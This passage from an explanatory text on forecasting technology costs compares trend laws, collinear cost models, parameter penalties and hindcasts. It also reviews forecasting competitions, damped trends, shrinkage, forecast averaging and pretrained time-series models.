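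A trend that stops after the forecast origin has a similar effect. Suppose a log cost falls by 0.10 a year for five more years and then stays flat, and ignore the noise. The naive forecast misses by 0.5 from year five onward. A forecast that continues the trend is exactly right at five years, but it misses by 0.5 at ten years and by 1.5 at twenty. Some forecasting methods therefore reduce the estimated trend gradually as they forecast further ahead.

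Laws that are not nested can cross too. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, compared the random walk with drift and the fitted trend line, taking each in turn as the truth. If the random walk is true, a line fitted to *T* years has an expected squared error of roughly

*K*²[1.2(*h* + *h*²/*T*) + 2*T*/15].

The last term arises because the line does not start from the latest value. This term is the same at every horizon, so it matters most for short forecasts. With *T* = 20, the line's expected squared error is 3.7 times the random walk's at one year ahead and 1.3 times at twenty years. The random walk's expected error remains smaller, but a small departure from the random walk's assumptions could make the line more accurate at long horizons.

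Something like this seems to have happened with British national income from 1870 to 1993. Clements and Hendry made forecasts from every starting point after the first fifty years. The simple trend line was the least accurate of their four methods up to about fifty years ahead, but beyond that the trend laws did better than the random walks. They warn that the results for the longest horizons rest on very few forecasts.

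They also simulated data from a trend line with deviations that faded by only a tenth each year. With fewer than fifty observations, the random walk, which has one parameter, forecast better than a three-parameter law of exactly the form that had generated the data.

### Variables that move together

Time, annual production and cumulative production rise together so closely that the extra variable in a three-parameter cost law is often nearly a copy of one already there. How badly this affects the estimates depends on the correlation *ρ* between the two variables. Compared with uncorrelated variables that vary as much, it multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by

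1/(1 − *ρ*²).

When two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about 5 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At 0.99 it is about 50 times, so the standard error is about seven times as large, and the forecaster would need about fifty times as much data to make up for it.

This does little harm while the variables keep moving together, because an estimate that gives too much weight to production gives too little to time, and the two errors cancel. They stop cancelling when production departs from its old path.

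The Nordhaus law, log cost = *b* + *at* + *c* log *x*, is an example. In the training window, cumulative production *x* follows an exponential trend with small deviations, and only those deviations give information about *c*. After the origin, a mistake in *c* adds an error equal to the mistake times the distance of log *x* from its old trend. This distance has the same role as *x*² − 8.25 in the parabola. Unlike the parabola's extra error, which always grows with the horizon, this error grows only if production leaves its trend, though over twenty years it usually will.

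Suppose that over a ten-year window a chemical's costs scatter by 5% around the law, while its cumulative production grows by 10% a year and typically deviates from that trend by 1%. Time and log cumulative production then have a correlation of about 0.999, and the standard error of *c* is 0.05/(0.01 × √10), or about 1.6. By the break-even rule, including both variables helps only if *c* is larger than 1.6. In Lafond and colleagues' table, only automobiles, milk and isopropyl alcohol have a Wright exponent that large.

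Now suppose annual output stops growing at the origin, when cumulative production is about ten times annual output. After ten years cumulative production has doubled, so its logarithm has risen by 0.69 instead of the 1.0 that the old trend implied, a shortfall of 0.31. After twenty years it has tripled, and the shortfall is 0.90. The mistake in *c* therefore adds a typical error of 0.49 after ten years and of 1.4, or a factor of four, after twenty.

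Both simpler laws would probably do better, even if one of them is wrong. If Wright's law is true with an exponent of −0.4, Moore's law does not account for the slowdown in cost reductions and forecasts costs that are too low. But its bias is only 0.12 after ten years and 0.36 after twenty.

### Does this explain the Nordhaus and SKC failures?

Nagy and colleagues blamed overfitting for the poor forecasts of both three-parameter laws. If they were right, the harder it was to separate a law's two variables in the data, the worse its forecasts should have been.

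The SKC law's two variables, this year's output and all earlier output, are easier to tell apart because annual output is much more erratic than cumulative output. For styrene, a plastics ingredient, yearly growth varied by 8.9 percentage points for annual production and 0.8 for cumulative. If annual output in the invented example typically deviates by 6% from its usual relation to earlier output, the standard error of annual output's coefficient is 0.26, about a sixth of the standard error in the Nordhaus law.

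| | Nordhaus | SKC |
|---|---|---|
| Typical deviation that reveals the extra coefficient | 1% | 6% |
| Standard error of the coefficient | 1.6 | 0.26 |
| Added error 10 years after output stops growing | 0.49 | about 0.18 |
| Added error 20 years after output stops growing | 1.4 | about 0.29 |

This agrees with the results, where the Nordhaus law failed far worse than the SKC law. The number of parameters alone would not predict this difference, since both laws have three. Nagy and colleagues took the Nordhaus result as a sign of how hard it is to separate learning from other sources of change.

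Estimation error explains the size of the SKC law's failure less well. In the 2013 error model, the steepest slope raises the typical log error twenty years ahead from about 1.0 to 1.25. The squares of independent errors add, so the extra parameter would have to contribute about 0.76, but the example gives 0.29. Shorter windows could account for much of the rest, because the team's expanding windows gave the longest forecasts the least data. With only five years of data and deviations of 4%, the standard error would double and the added error would reach about 0.6. Estimation error could therefore explain most of the gap, but only under assumptions chosen to favor that explanation.

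A law with the wrong form could produce the same pattern. Lafond and colleagues point out that causation may also run from price to production, since a lower price can lead people to buy more. The estimated coefficient on production would then mix the effect of production on cost with the effect of price on demand. A longer training window reduces estimation error but would not remove this bias.

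Hindcasts with longer windows would therefore help to separate the two explanations. Another useful test is whether the three-parameter laws do worse mainly on technologies whose production growth changed after the forecast origin, as they should if estimation error is the cause.

Either way, the contest does not rule out a separate effect of annual output on cost. Shmueli quotes a 1991 paper by Hagerty and Srinivasan warning that "a parsimonious but less true model can have a higher predictive validity". Economies of scale could be real and the SKC law could still lose, because a few years of smooth growth provide too little information to measure them.

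## Penalties for parameters, and how they compare with a hindcast

A forecaster with a short record may not want to hold any of it back to test whether an extra parameter helps. They can instead fit every law to the whole record and add a penalty to its in-sample error for each parameter.

### Four ways to score a law on the whole record

Suppose a law fitted by least squares to *n* points leaves a sum of squared errors SSE. Let *k* be the number of quantities the forecaster estimated. This includes the variance of the deviations, so *k* is 3 for a straight line and 4 for a parabola. Three penalties are in common use:

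| Criterion | Formula |
|---|---|
| Akaike's criterion (AIC) | *n* ln(SSE/*n*) + 2*k* |
| Small-sample form (AICc) | AIC + 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1) |
| Bayesian criterion (BIC) | *n* ln(SSE/*n*) + *k* ln *n* |

A lower score is better. Only the difference between two scores matters, and both laws must describe the same data on the same scale.

AIC, which Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the early 1970s, estimates how well a fitted law would predict a fresh set of data from the same process. If a straight line is the true law and the deviations have variance σ², a line fitted to ten yearly prices has an expected in-sample sum of squared errors of 8σ². For ten new prices from the same years, that fitted line's expected sum is 12σ². For a parabola, the figures are 7σ² and 13σ². Each coefficient lowers the expected sum by σ² in-sample and raises it by σ² on fresh data. Hansen and Timmermann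 note that this gap of 2σ² per coefficient motivated Akaike's penalty. The reasoning assumes independent deviations, a law of roughly the right form, and many more points than parameters.

AICc has the same aim as AIC but doesn't assume a large sample. Instead, it assumes that the deviations follow a bell curve. With ten data points, its correction to AIC is large.

BIC, from a 1978 paper by Gideon Schwarz, instead approximates how probable each law is, given the data, if all the candidates were equally probable beforehand. It assumes that one of them is true. Its penalty grows with the length of the record, so with enough data it selects the true law. AIC has about a 16% chance of keeping one useless parameter, however long the record.

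Leave-one-out cross-validation needs no formula for the penalty. It is k-fold cross-validation with one point in each part, so each point is predicted from all the others. On long records it ranks laws almost exactly as AIC does. The law need not be true, but the deviation at the omitted point must be unrelated to the deviations at neighbouring points.

These penalties don't help much in choosing between Moore's law and Wright's. Both laws have two coefficients, so the penalties cancel and the law with the smaller in-sample error scores better under all three formulas.

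### What a third coefficient costs on ten points

Going from a line to a parabola on ten points adds 2 to the penalty under AIC, 2.3 under BIC and 6 under AICc. To offset this, the sum of squares must shrink to e<sup>−0.2</sup>, e<sup>−0.23</sup> or e<sup>−0.6</sup> times its value for the line, a reduction of about 18%, 21% or 45%.

These thresholds concern error at points like those already fitted, where the third coefficient adds a tenth of σ² to the expected squared error of each prediction. Ten years past the end of the window, the last section's formula gives an increase of (202²/528)σ², or about 77σ². That is more than 770 times as much, and none of the four methods accounts for it.

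For two nested laws that differ by one parameter, the omission does not bias the choice between them. The break-even curvature is the same at every horizon, so a criterion that weighs the parabola correctly at the fitted points also weighs it correctly ten years out. But the criterion will sometimes choose the wrong law, and the resulting loss of accuracy depends heavily on the horizon. The table assumes that the true law is a straight line with deviations of 10%, and that the forecaster uses one criterion to choose between the line and the parabola.

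| How the forecaster chooses | Chance of picking the parabola | Typical log error 1 year ahead | Typical log error 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the line | 0% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| AICc | 5% | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| BIC | 22% | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| AIC | 25% | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Always the parabola | 100% | 0.15 | 0.90 |

One year ahead, the choice of criterion hardly matters. Ten years ahead, AIC removes surprisingly little of the harm from the useless curvature, although it rejects the curvature three times out of four. It accepts the curvature only when noise has made the estimate large, and those cases produce the wildest forecasts. Even with AICc, which wrongly accepts the curvature 5% of the time, the typical error is more than twice that of the straight line.

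A stricter criterion is more likely to reject a parameter that would improve the forecast. If the true curvature were twice the break-even value, the parabola would forecast much better at ten years, but AICc would still fail to select it more than half the time.

### When every penalty picks the wrong curve

The invented price series introduced earlier breaks the assumption of independent deviations, because its price stays above the trend for three years and then below it for four. The table shows scores for the three curves on the first ten years, with AIC, BIC and AICc given relative to the line. The hindcast, which also uses only those ten years, fits each curve to years 1 to 6 and forecasts years 7 to 10, then moves the origin forward a year at a time, for ten forecasts in all. The last column gives the error in years 11 to 15.

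| Curve | AIC | BIC | AICc | Leave-one-out error | Hindcast error | Error in years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | **0.063** | **0.052** |
| Parabola | +1.6 | +1.9 | +5.6 | 0.068 | 0.22 | 0.094 |
| Cubic | **−20.7** | **−20.1** | **−9.7** | **0.018** | 0.26 | 0.93 |

All three penalties and leave-one-out cross-validation ranked the cubic first by a wide margin, although its forecasts were the worst. The penalties fail on this series for the same reason as an ordinary significance test: they treat ten related deviations as independent. Cross-validation fails because each omitted year has neighbours on both sides that share its deviation, which makes the gap easy to fill.

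The hindcast ranked the line first only because of the forecasts from one origin, year 6. The cubic fitted to years 1 to 6 gave $90 for year 10, when the price was $45. On the six forecasts from the other three origins, the cubic did better than the line, with an error of 0.053 against 0.070. A hindcast on a single ten-year record is also weak evidence, though this one did at least measure forecast error.

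### Penalties designed for long forecasts

Some econometricians have tried to repair the penalty instead. In *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection* (2010), Bruce Hansen considers forecasts made by regressing the outcome directly on variables known *h* periods earlier. The errors of these forecasts overlap, and Hansen shows that the right penalty then depends on how strongly the predictors and errors persist from one period to the next, rather than being a fixed amount per parameter.

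In a simple case, where the *k* predictors each have a correlation *ρ* with their own previous value and the error is a sum of *h* equal shocks, the correct penalty replaces *k* with

*k* × [1 + 2 Σ *ρ*<sup>*j*</sup>(1 − *j*/*h*)], summing over *j* from 1 to *h* − 1.

With *ρ* = 0.9 and a horizon of ten, the term in brackets is 7.3, so the AIC penalty for each parameter should be 14.6 instead of 2. As *ρ* approaches 1, the term approaches *h*. AIC, leave-one-out cross-validation and similar criteria therefore admit too many parameters, and the problem gets worse as the horizon lengthens.

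A ten-year forecast of Moore's law shows where the factor *h* comes from. The forecaster can estimate the drift from yearly changes and multiply it by ten, or average all the overlapping ten-year changes in the record. In both cases, by the random-walk formula from the last section, error in the estimated drift adds about *h*/*m* as much to the expected squared error as the future shocks do, where *m* is the number of yearly changes. AIC assumes this ratio is 1/*m*. Applying AIC to the ten-year changes therefore sets the threshold for the squared drift ten times too low, while applying it to the yearly changes gives the right threshold for any horizon.

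This makes the choice between the two methods important. Economists call the first an iterated forecast and the second a direct one. According to *Variable Selection and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems*, iterated forecasts do better when estimation error is the main problem, as in small samples and at long horizons. Direct forecasts may do better when the law wrongly describes how the series moves from one period to the next. That favours yearly changes for most cost records.

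Hansen's preferred remedy is leave-*h*-out cross-validation. The forecaster removes the point to be predicted and the *h* − 1 points on either side of it, so that no remaining observation shares a shock with the predicted point. The score is an approximately unbiased estimate of the forecast error *h* steps ahead. In simulations with 50 observations, Hansen used it to choose between an estimated regression and a forecast of zero, and also to average the two. The average did best in nearly every case. At eight and twelve steps ahead, the gap between leave-*h*-out and leave-one-out was large when the series was persistent.

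For cost forecasting, the remedy is limited first by its need for a record several times as long as the horizon, since a ten-year horizon means removing up to 19 observations at a time. Second, Hansen's sketched proofs assume stationarity, meaning that the predictors keep varying over the same range. Drift estimated from yearly changes meets this assumption. A parabola in time does not, because the year being forecast always lies outside the range of the data, and the harm from a wrong curvature grows much faster than *h*.

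*Multistep Prediction in Autoregressive Processes* (Ing, 2003) comes closer to that case. It gives formulas for the errors of iterated and direct forecasts that also cover series with a time trend, and two examples in which results for stationary series fail for nonstationary ones. So there is no general multiplier to apply to AIC's penalty for a trend. For a polynomial, it is simpler to calculate the extra error at the horizon directly, as in the last section.

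### The case against holding data back

Inoue and Kilian argue in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (working paper 2002, published 2005) that many applied economists are wrong to distrust a relationship that is significant in-sample but disappears in a hindcast. Extra variables always improve the fit, but an ordinary significance test allows for that, because its threshold rises with the number of variables. A hindcast also doesn't protect against a researcher who tries many laws, because the researcher can see how each one performed "out of sample" and then try another.

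They attribute the disappearing relationships to hindcasts having less power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real effect. They compared the usual full-sample tests with hindcasts from a single origin and from a rolling one. When the researcher had tried only one law, the full-sample tests detected a real effect more often in every setting. When the researcher had tried two laws and corrected the thresholds for this, the one-sided full-sample test still detected a real effect more often, but the two-sided full-sample test sometimes did worse than the rolling hindcast.

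Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, show why hindcasts lose statistical power. For nested laws in large samples, the usual hindcast statistic equals a standard test statistic from the whole record, minus the same statistic from the first training window, plus a constant. The evidence in the first window is therefore subtracted from the total. They calculate that starting the hindcast three-quarters of the way through the record, instead of one quarter, loses as much power as discarding about 42% of the data.

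Diebold, whose test with Mariano made out-of-sample comparisons popular, wrote on a blog that in the settings Hansen and Timmermann studied, such a comparison loses statistical power and "delivers no extra benefit" in return. The abstract of the published 2015 article is milder. In it, Diebold still rejects the idea that hindcasts are the best protection against overfitting, but accepts that they are useful for learning how laws performed in particular historical episodes.

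### What a hindcast buys for the lost power

Peter Hansen and Timmermann disagree with Diebold's conclusion. In a reply to Diebold, they simulated a researcher who has 50 observations and tries every combination of four predictors from a pool, none of which has any real effect. In-sample, a single combination has a 5% chance of appearing to beat the true law by a set margin. In a hindcast, the researcher would have to try all 4,845 combinations from a pool of 20 predictors to have the same chance. Beating the true law by luck is harder in a hindcast because errors in estimating the larger law's parameters make its forecasts worse.

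This seems to contradict Inoue and Kilian, but they assume that the researcher corrects the thresholds to account for every law tried. If everyone did this, full-sample tests would be just as safe. The handicap is valuable when readers don't know how many laws a researcher tried, which is usually the case. But it doesn't protect them completely, because Hansen and Timmermann report that choosing the most flattering start date for the hindcast can raise the rate of false findings from 5% to more than 20%.

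The other defence is that full-sample methods rely on assumptions that forecasting laws rarely meet. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, designed their tests for laws that may have the wrong form or leave out part of how the series behaves. Their tests also keep estimation error in the comparison instead of letting it vanish as the sample grows. In effect, the tests compare forecasting methods, each consisting of a law and the window used to fit it. This comparison is more relevant because a forecaster has to use the whole method. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, extend the approach to laws that share some of their terms, again without assuming that any law is right.

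When relationships change over time, hindcasts have both a drawback and an advantage. Inoue and Kilian point out that if a relationship held for only part of the record, a full-sample test will detect it in a long enough series, while a hindcast may not. That is a drawback for someone studying history, but a forecaster would not mind missing a relationship that had ended, and would want to know if a law had stopped working ten years ago. Hansen and Timmermann value hindcasts for such cases because errors from successive origins show when a method worked and when it failed.

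Both sides largely agree that they are discussing different questions. Inoue and Kilian ask whether a predictive relationship exists. They say that choosing the law that forecasts better is a separate question, and that the better choice may be a law that is wrong. The loss of statistical power also matters less for technology costs than for a single economic series, because researchers can pool dozens of cost records.

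### The Clark-West correction

Someone who has run a hindcast can still use it to test whether the larger law is true. If its extra parameters are really zero, estimating them inflates its average squared error by about the average squared gap between the two forecasts. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, published in 2007, propose taking it out:

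1. Calculate each law's average squared forecast error.
2. Calculate the average squared difference between the two laws' forecasts.
3. Subtract this from the larger law's average squared error.
4. Test whether the corrected error is significantly below the smaller law's, allowing for overlap between forecasts. A statistic above 1.645 is significant at about the 5% level.

In 48 sets of simulations of forecasts one step ahead, a test designed to reject a true smaller law 10% of the time had a median rejection rate of 0.8% without the correction and 8% with it. The corrected test is less reliable further ahead. For forecasts twelve steps ahead, it wrongly rejected the smaller law up to 19% of the time.

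Clark and West apply the correction to American economic growth from 1985 to 2004. The smaller law predicted each quarter's growth from the previous quarter's, and the larger one added an index of economic activity. With a fixed-length window, the average squared error was 3.89 for the smaller law and 3.93 for the larger. After the correction, the larger law did better, with a test statistic of 2.07. The index contains information about future growth, but forecasts that used it in this way were slightly worse than forecasts without it.

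The conflict is much sharper at long horizons. Suppose the line and the parabola are fitted to ten points, and the true curvature is half the break-even value. Ten years ahead, the expected squared error is 23σ² for the line and 81σ² for the parabola, and the expected squared gap between their forecasts is 97σ². The corrected figure for the parabola is therefore −16σ², far better than the line's. Since no squared error can be negative, the corrected figure is not a measure of forecast accuracy. The correction favors the parabola because the true path bends, but a forecaster should still use the line because its expected error is smaller.

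Hansen and Timmermann warn that the correction also removes the handicap that makes it hard for a poor law to pass a hindcast, so a researcher who has tried many laws loses that protection by using it.

Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, later devised a full-sample test of whether a variable's effect is estimated precisely enough to improve forecasts, not just whether it exists. By the break-even rule, one extra parameter improves forecasts on average only if its true value is more than one standard error from zero. To conclude at the 5% level that it is, a forecaster needs an estimate about 2.65 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 1.96.

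### Which tool to use

For forecasts one or two steps ahead from a reasonably long record, AICc is a good default because it uses all the data and takes a few seconds to compute. The forecaster should first check whether successive deviations from the fitted law are correlated. If they are, fitting the law to yearly changes often removes most of the correlation, which makes the penalty roughly correct.

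A full-sample test is better than a hindcast for finding out whether a term is real, for example whether production affects cost once time is in the formula. A government deciding on a subsidy needs to know this even if the term doesn't improve forecasts. Someone who has only the hindcast errors can use the Clark-West correction to answer the same question. The 2013 contest compared uncorrected errors, which was right for ranking forecasters.

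For forecasts five or more years ahead, laws should be scored on their errors at that distance. With data on dozens of technologies, this means using the uncorrected errors from a pooled hindcast. With one long series, leave-*h*-out cross-validation is an option if the law has no time trend beyond a constant drift. AICc is still useful beforehand for cutting a long list of candidate laws to two or three, because testing fewer laws in the hindcast makes it less likely that one wins by luck.

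With one short series and a long horizon, no method can help much. The forecaster can calculate how much error the extra parameter would add at the horizon of interest and leave it out unless its estimate is several standard errors from zero. If a penalty and a hindcast disagree, it is worth finding out why before trusting either. Hansen and Timmermann advise reporting both, and consider a good hindcast by a law that fits poorly in-sample more likely to be luck.

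## When more complex models forecast better

The advice to leave out a doubtful parameter resembles an older, broader rule that simple forecasting methods beat complex ones. Reviews and public competitions supported this rule for decades. But since 2018, methods with far more parameters have won several competitions, and how they won shows which kinds of complexity help.

### Ninety-seven comparisons

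*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) compiles 97 comparisons from 32 papers. The simple method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. Green and Armstrong spent more than two years asking for evidence that complexity improves accuracy, and report that none of the 32 papers showed, on balance, that it does.

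They call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, and they explicitly leave out the number of variables. Averaging the forecasts of several methods therefore counts as simple, and so does an American election forecast with 27 variables. Bayesian methods count as complex because most people cannot follow them. Colleagues suggested further studies, but few fitted this definition, typically because they equated complexity with the number of variables.

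So the review is only indirect evidence about parameters. The election forecast weights all 27 variables equally, which leaves almost no weights to estimate. Its errors were 48% lower than those of the typical regression among the nine that supplied the variables.

The tally has other weaknesses. Green and Armstrong rated the methods themselves, and they call their estimate crude. They also count ties in favour of simplicity. Some comparisons set a few good simple methods against the average of many complex ones. In one competition, the typical errors of six simple methods were about 10% smaller than those of 22 neural networks. The best network's error would be more useful to a forecaster, provided there was a way to identify that network in advance. In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, a commentary on a companion paper, Fildes and Petropoulos (2014) accept conservative forecasting as advice for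 the average case but object to applying any rule without looking at the data.

### The Makridakis competitions

Competitions are a more controlled test, because every entry faces the same series and hidden outcomes. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis organized the best-known ones. In 1979, he and Michèle Hibon found that simple methods were at least as accurate as sophisticated statistical ones. According to Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, statisticians reacted badly to this finding, but his first two competitions gave similar results.

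The third competition, M3, whose results appeared in 2000, used 3,003 series. The University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* gives the minimum length of a yearly series as 14 observations, so some were as short as technology cost records. The organisers again concluded that sophisticated methods were not necessarily more accurate. The best entry was a simple method called Theta, which in effect averages a straight trend line with a forecast based mainly on recent values.

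The M4 forecasting competition, in 2018, used 100,000 time series. The winner was Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, who combined a neural network with exponential smoothing, a standard method that forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with the most weight on recent ones. His error was 9.4% lower than the organisers' benchmark, an average of three smoothing methods. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *The M4 Competition*, report that none of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat the benchmark, and only one beat a naive forecast adjusted for the seasons.

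Makridakis and Petropoulos describe M4 as the start of a "forecasting spring" and report that its winner was 19.3% more accurate than the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Theta's lead over the same benchmark in M3 was also about 19%, measured the same way. The 2.46% they report for Theta is the gap in percentage points between average errors of 13.0% and 15.5%. The M4 winner's lead over a good combination of simple methods is better evidence that something had changed since M3.

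The M5 competition, in 2020, was a clearer break. The task was to forecast the daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products in ten stores over the next 28 days, using more than five years of history. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that each of the top 50 entries beat the best statistical benchmark by more than 14%. The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, beat it by 22.4%. Most of the leading entries whose methods are known used LightGBM, a program that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The winner trained 220 such models, each on many products at once, and averaged six of them for every forecast.

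Still, only 415 of the 5,507 teams beat the simple benchmark, and more than half did worse than a naive forecast. If every team had chosen its best submission, 672 would have beaten the benchmark. The organisers think misleading validation scores probably led teams to choose worse ones. Nearly all the top 50 teams tested their methods on at least the last four 28-day periods, a hindcast with several origins.

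The size of the gains also depended on the scoring. The organisers scored sales at twelve levels, from the company total down to one product in one store, and gave each level equal weight. The 154 series for stores, states, categories and departments therefore accounted for three-quarters of the score. The top 50 entries beat the benchmark by an average of 40% on total sales, but by only about 3% on the 42,686 series for individual products. Some of the advantage came from having more information, because the best benchmark used only past sales while the winners also used prices, promotions and holidays. When the organisers added promotions and special events to one of their smoothing methods, its accuracy improved by about 6%.

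### A parameter that flattens the forecast

Some extra parameters make long-range forecasts less extreme. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie proposed a well-known example in 1985, the damped trend. If *b* is the estimated yearly trend and *φ* is a number between 0 and 1, the forecast *h* years ahead is

latest value + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*<sup>*h*</sup>) × *b*.

With *φ* = 1 this is an ordinary trend, and with *φ* = 0 it is a naive forecast. With *φ* = 0.9, the forecast change is 90% of the trend in the first year and 81% in the second, and the total never exceeds nine years' worth of the trend. An error in *b* can therefore shift the forecast by at most nine times its size, whereas in an ordinary trend its effect keeps growing with the horizon.

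Damping has a cost, because the forecast will be too cautious if the trend really does continue. If *D* is the sum in brackets, the expected squared error is

*K*²(*h* + *D*²/*m*) + (*h* − *D*)²*μ*²,

where, as before, *K* is the volatility, *μ* the true drift and *m* the number of yearly changes used to estimate it. The last term is the cost of caution. The table gives typical log errors for the earlier examples of aluminium and solar modules, assuming a window of five changes, independent shocks and *φ* fixed at 0.9.

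| | Aluminium, 10 years | Aluminium, 20 years | Solar modules, 10 years | Solar modules, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | **0.32** | 0.54 | 1.11 | 2.11 |
| Full trend | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.50 |
| Damped trend | 0.34 | **0.52** | **0.74** | **1.48** |

The damped trend is best in three of the four cases and close to the best in the other, even though the formula assumes that the trend never slows. Damping limits the damage from a badly estimated trend. With 33 yearly changes, the trend estimate for solar modules is much better, and damping raises the typical error ten years ahead from 0.54 to 0.65.

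Estimating *φ* from the data adds some error, but the forecast always lies between no change and the full trend, which limits the error a wrong *φ* can cause. The error from a wrong curvature in a parabola has no such limit.

### Borrowing from other series

Farmer and Lafond gave all 53 technologies the same carry-over of shocks because separate estimates were too erratic. Even with each technology's full record, eight of the separate estimates were at the extremes of +1 or −1. Acrylonitrile and phenol, two chemicals with 14 years of data each, got +1 and −1. This would mean that a shock to acrylonitrile repeats in full the next year, while a shock to phenol is completely reversed. The two chemicals probably do not behave so differently, and the gap looks like noise. The shared value is based on more than 6,000 forecasts.

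Sharing one value, or pooling, removes nearly all the estimation error but ignores real differences between technologies. A compromise is to pull each technology's estimate part of the way toward the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose that the true drifts of a group of chemicals vary around a known average with standard deviation *s*. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error gives the chemical's own record the weight

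*s*² / (*s*² + *K*²/*m*)

and gives the rest to the group average. The weight is small when the record is short or noisy, or when the chemicals are much alike.

With *s* = 0.02, a volatility of 0.08 and five yearly changes, the weight is 0.24. Using only the chemical's own record gives a typical error of 0.44 ten years ahead. Giving every chemical the average drift reduces this to 0.32, and shrinkage reduces it to 0.31. These numbers are invented, though they resemble those for many chemicals in the cost database.

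Shrinkage forecasts slightly better than full pooling, even though it has many more parameters because it gives every technology its own drift. Each drift estimate puts only about a quarter of its weight on that technology's own record and the rest on the average across technologies. The M5 entries applied the same idea on a larger scale. Essentially all of the top 50 trained their models across many products, so the models could use data from thousands of other products to estimate how a holiday or price cut affects a product with an erratic record.

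### Averaging forecasts

Averaging forecasts also adds complexity to a model without making its forecasts more erratic. In the earlier ten-point example, a forecaster can take the midpoint between a straight line's forecast and a parabola's. This includes half of the estimated curvature, so it is a form of shrinkage. The table gives typical log errors ten years ahead.

| True curvature | Line | Parabola | Average of the two |
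|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.19** | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| At the break-even value | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.65** |
| Twice the break-even value | 1.77 | **0.90** | 1.00 |

When the line and the parabola are equally good, their average is much better than either, because the line has no bend and the parabola bends too much or in the wrong place. In the other two cases, the average avoids the worst error. This is useful because forecasters usually don't know the true curvature.

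In M4, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. Makridakis and colleagues note in their M5 paper that a simple median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as the two best M4 entries. Averaging cannot remove errors that all the forecasts share, such as those from future shocks. If six forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the typical error by only about 9%.

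### From one-layer models to pretrained ones

In 2023, Ailing Zeng and colleagues' *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* compared single-layer linear models with transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The linear models forecast better on all nine benchmark datasets, often by 20% to 50%. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, including a later model with only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters that matched a strong transformer. It had about a tenth as many parameters as one of the linear models that had started the dispute. So that "simple" linear model had roughly 100,000 parameters or more, which was workable because each dataset held thousands of observations.

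Networks trained from scratch on one dataset can still overfit badly. In *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), a contest to forecast temperatures far ahead, a transformer had a squared error of 0.03 on the training data, 0.53 on the validation data and 1.44 on the test data. A linear model had a test error of 0.52.

Developers of the strongest current models train a network with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters on a large collection of series, and then fix the parameters. A user gives the model the history of a new series and gets a forecast, without estimating any parameters from that series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that each of three pretrained models had a lower total error than every statistical or neural baseline listed on the GIFT-Eval benchmark. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), pretrained models consistently beat classical statistical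 methods on ten live datasets, but no single model was best at everything. Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) found in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* that further training on the series of interest can also help.

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tests six pretrained models, with 11 million to 200 million parameters, at increasing horizons. For Polish electricity demand 672 hours ahead, the best had an error of 6.4%, against 19% for ARIMA, a standard statistical method. For a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, a random walk with drift was as good as any pretrained model one day ahead. But over 252 trading days, about a year, the best pretrained model had an error of 8.3% and the random walk 9.7%.

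These margins probably overstate the pretrained models' advantage. Electricity demand has daily and weekly cycles, but none of the three statistical baselines was a seasonal one, such as a forecast that copies the same hour of the previous week. The share price result comes from only about thirty separate one-year periods. Unlike the electricity and traffic data, the share prices were also old enough that the models' developers could have trained on them.

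Pretrained models can also badly understate their uncertainty at long horizons. Michael and colleagues asked each model for a range that should contain 80% of the outcomes. In forecasts of traffic at a road junction half an hour ahead, at one-second steps, about 93% of the outcomes fell outside the range given by TimesFM, the largest model, and about 76% fell outside the range given by Moirai-2.0, the smallest. The shares for Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within six percentage points of the target at every horizon. *LiveHouse-TS* ranked Moirai-2.0 first for forecasts that include uncertainty, so a model can rank first overall and still do badly at one horizon or on one kind of data.

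### Twelve thousand parameters and twelve months of data

Pretrained models are trained on huge amounts of data, but some financial economists argue that very large models can work with very little data. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou forecast the next month's return on the American stock market. They used random nonlinear formulas to turn 15 standard financial and economic variables into as many as 12,000 new ones, then fitted a coefficient to each using only the previous 12 months. Trading on the forecasts worked better when the model had far more parameters than months of data.

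Part of the explanation is shrinkage. With more coefficients than months, infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit the twelve returns exactly. Kelly and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and so picks a combination in which they are all small. This keeps the forecasts from swinging wildly.

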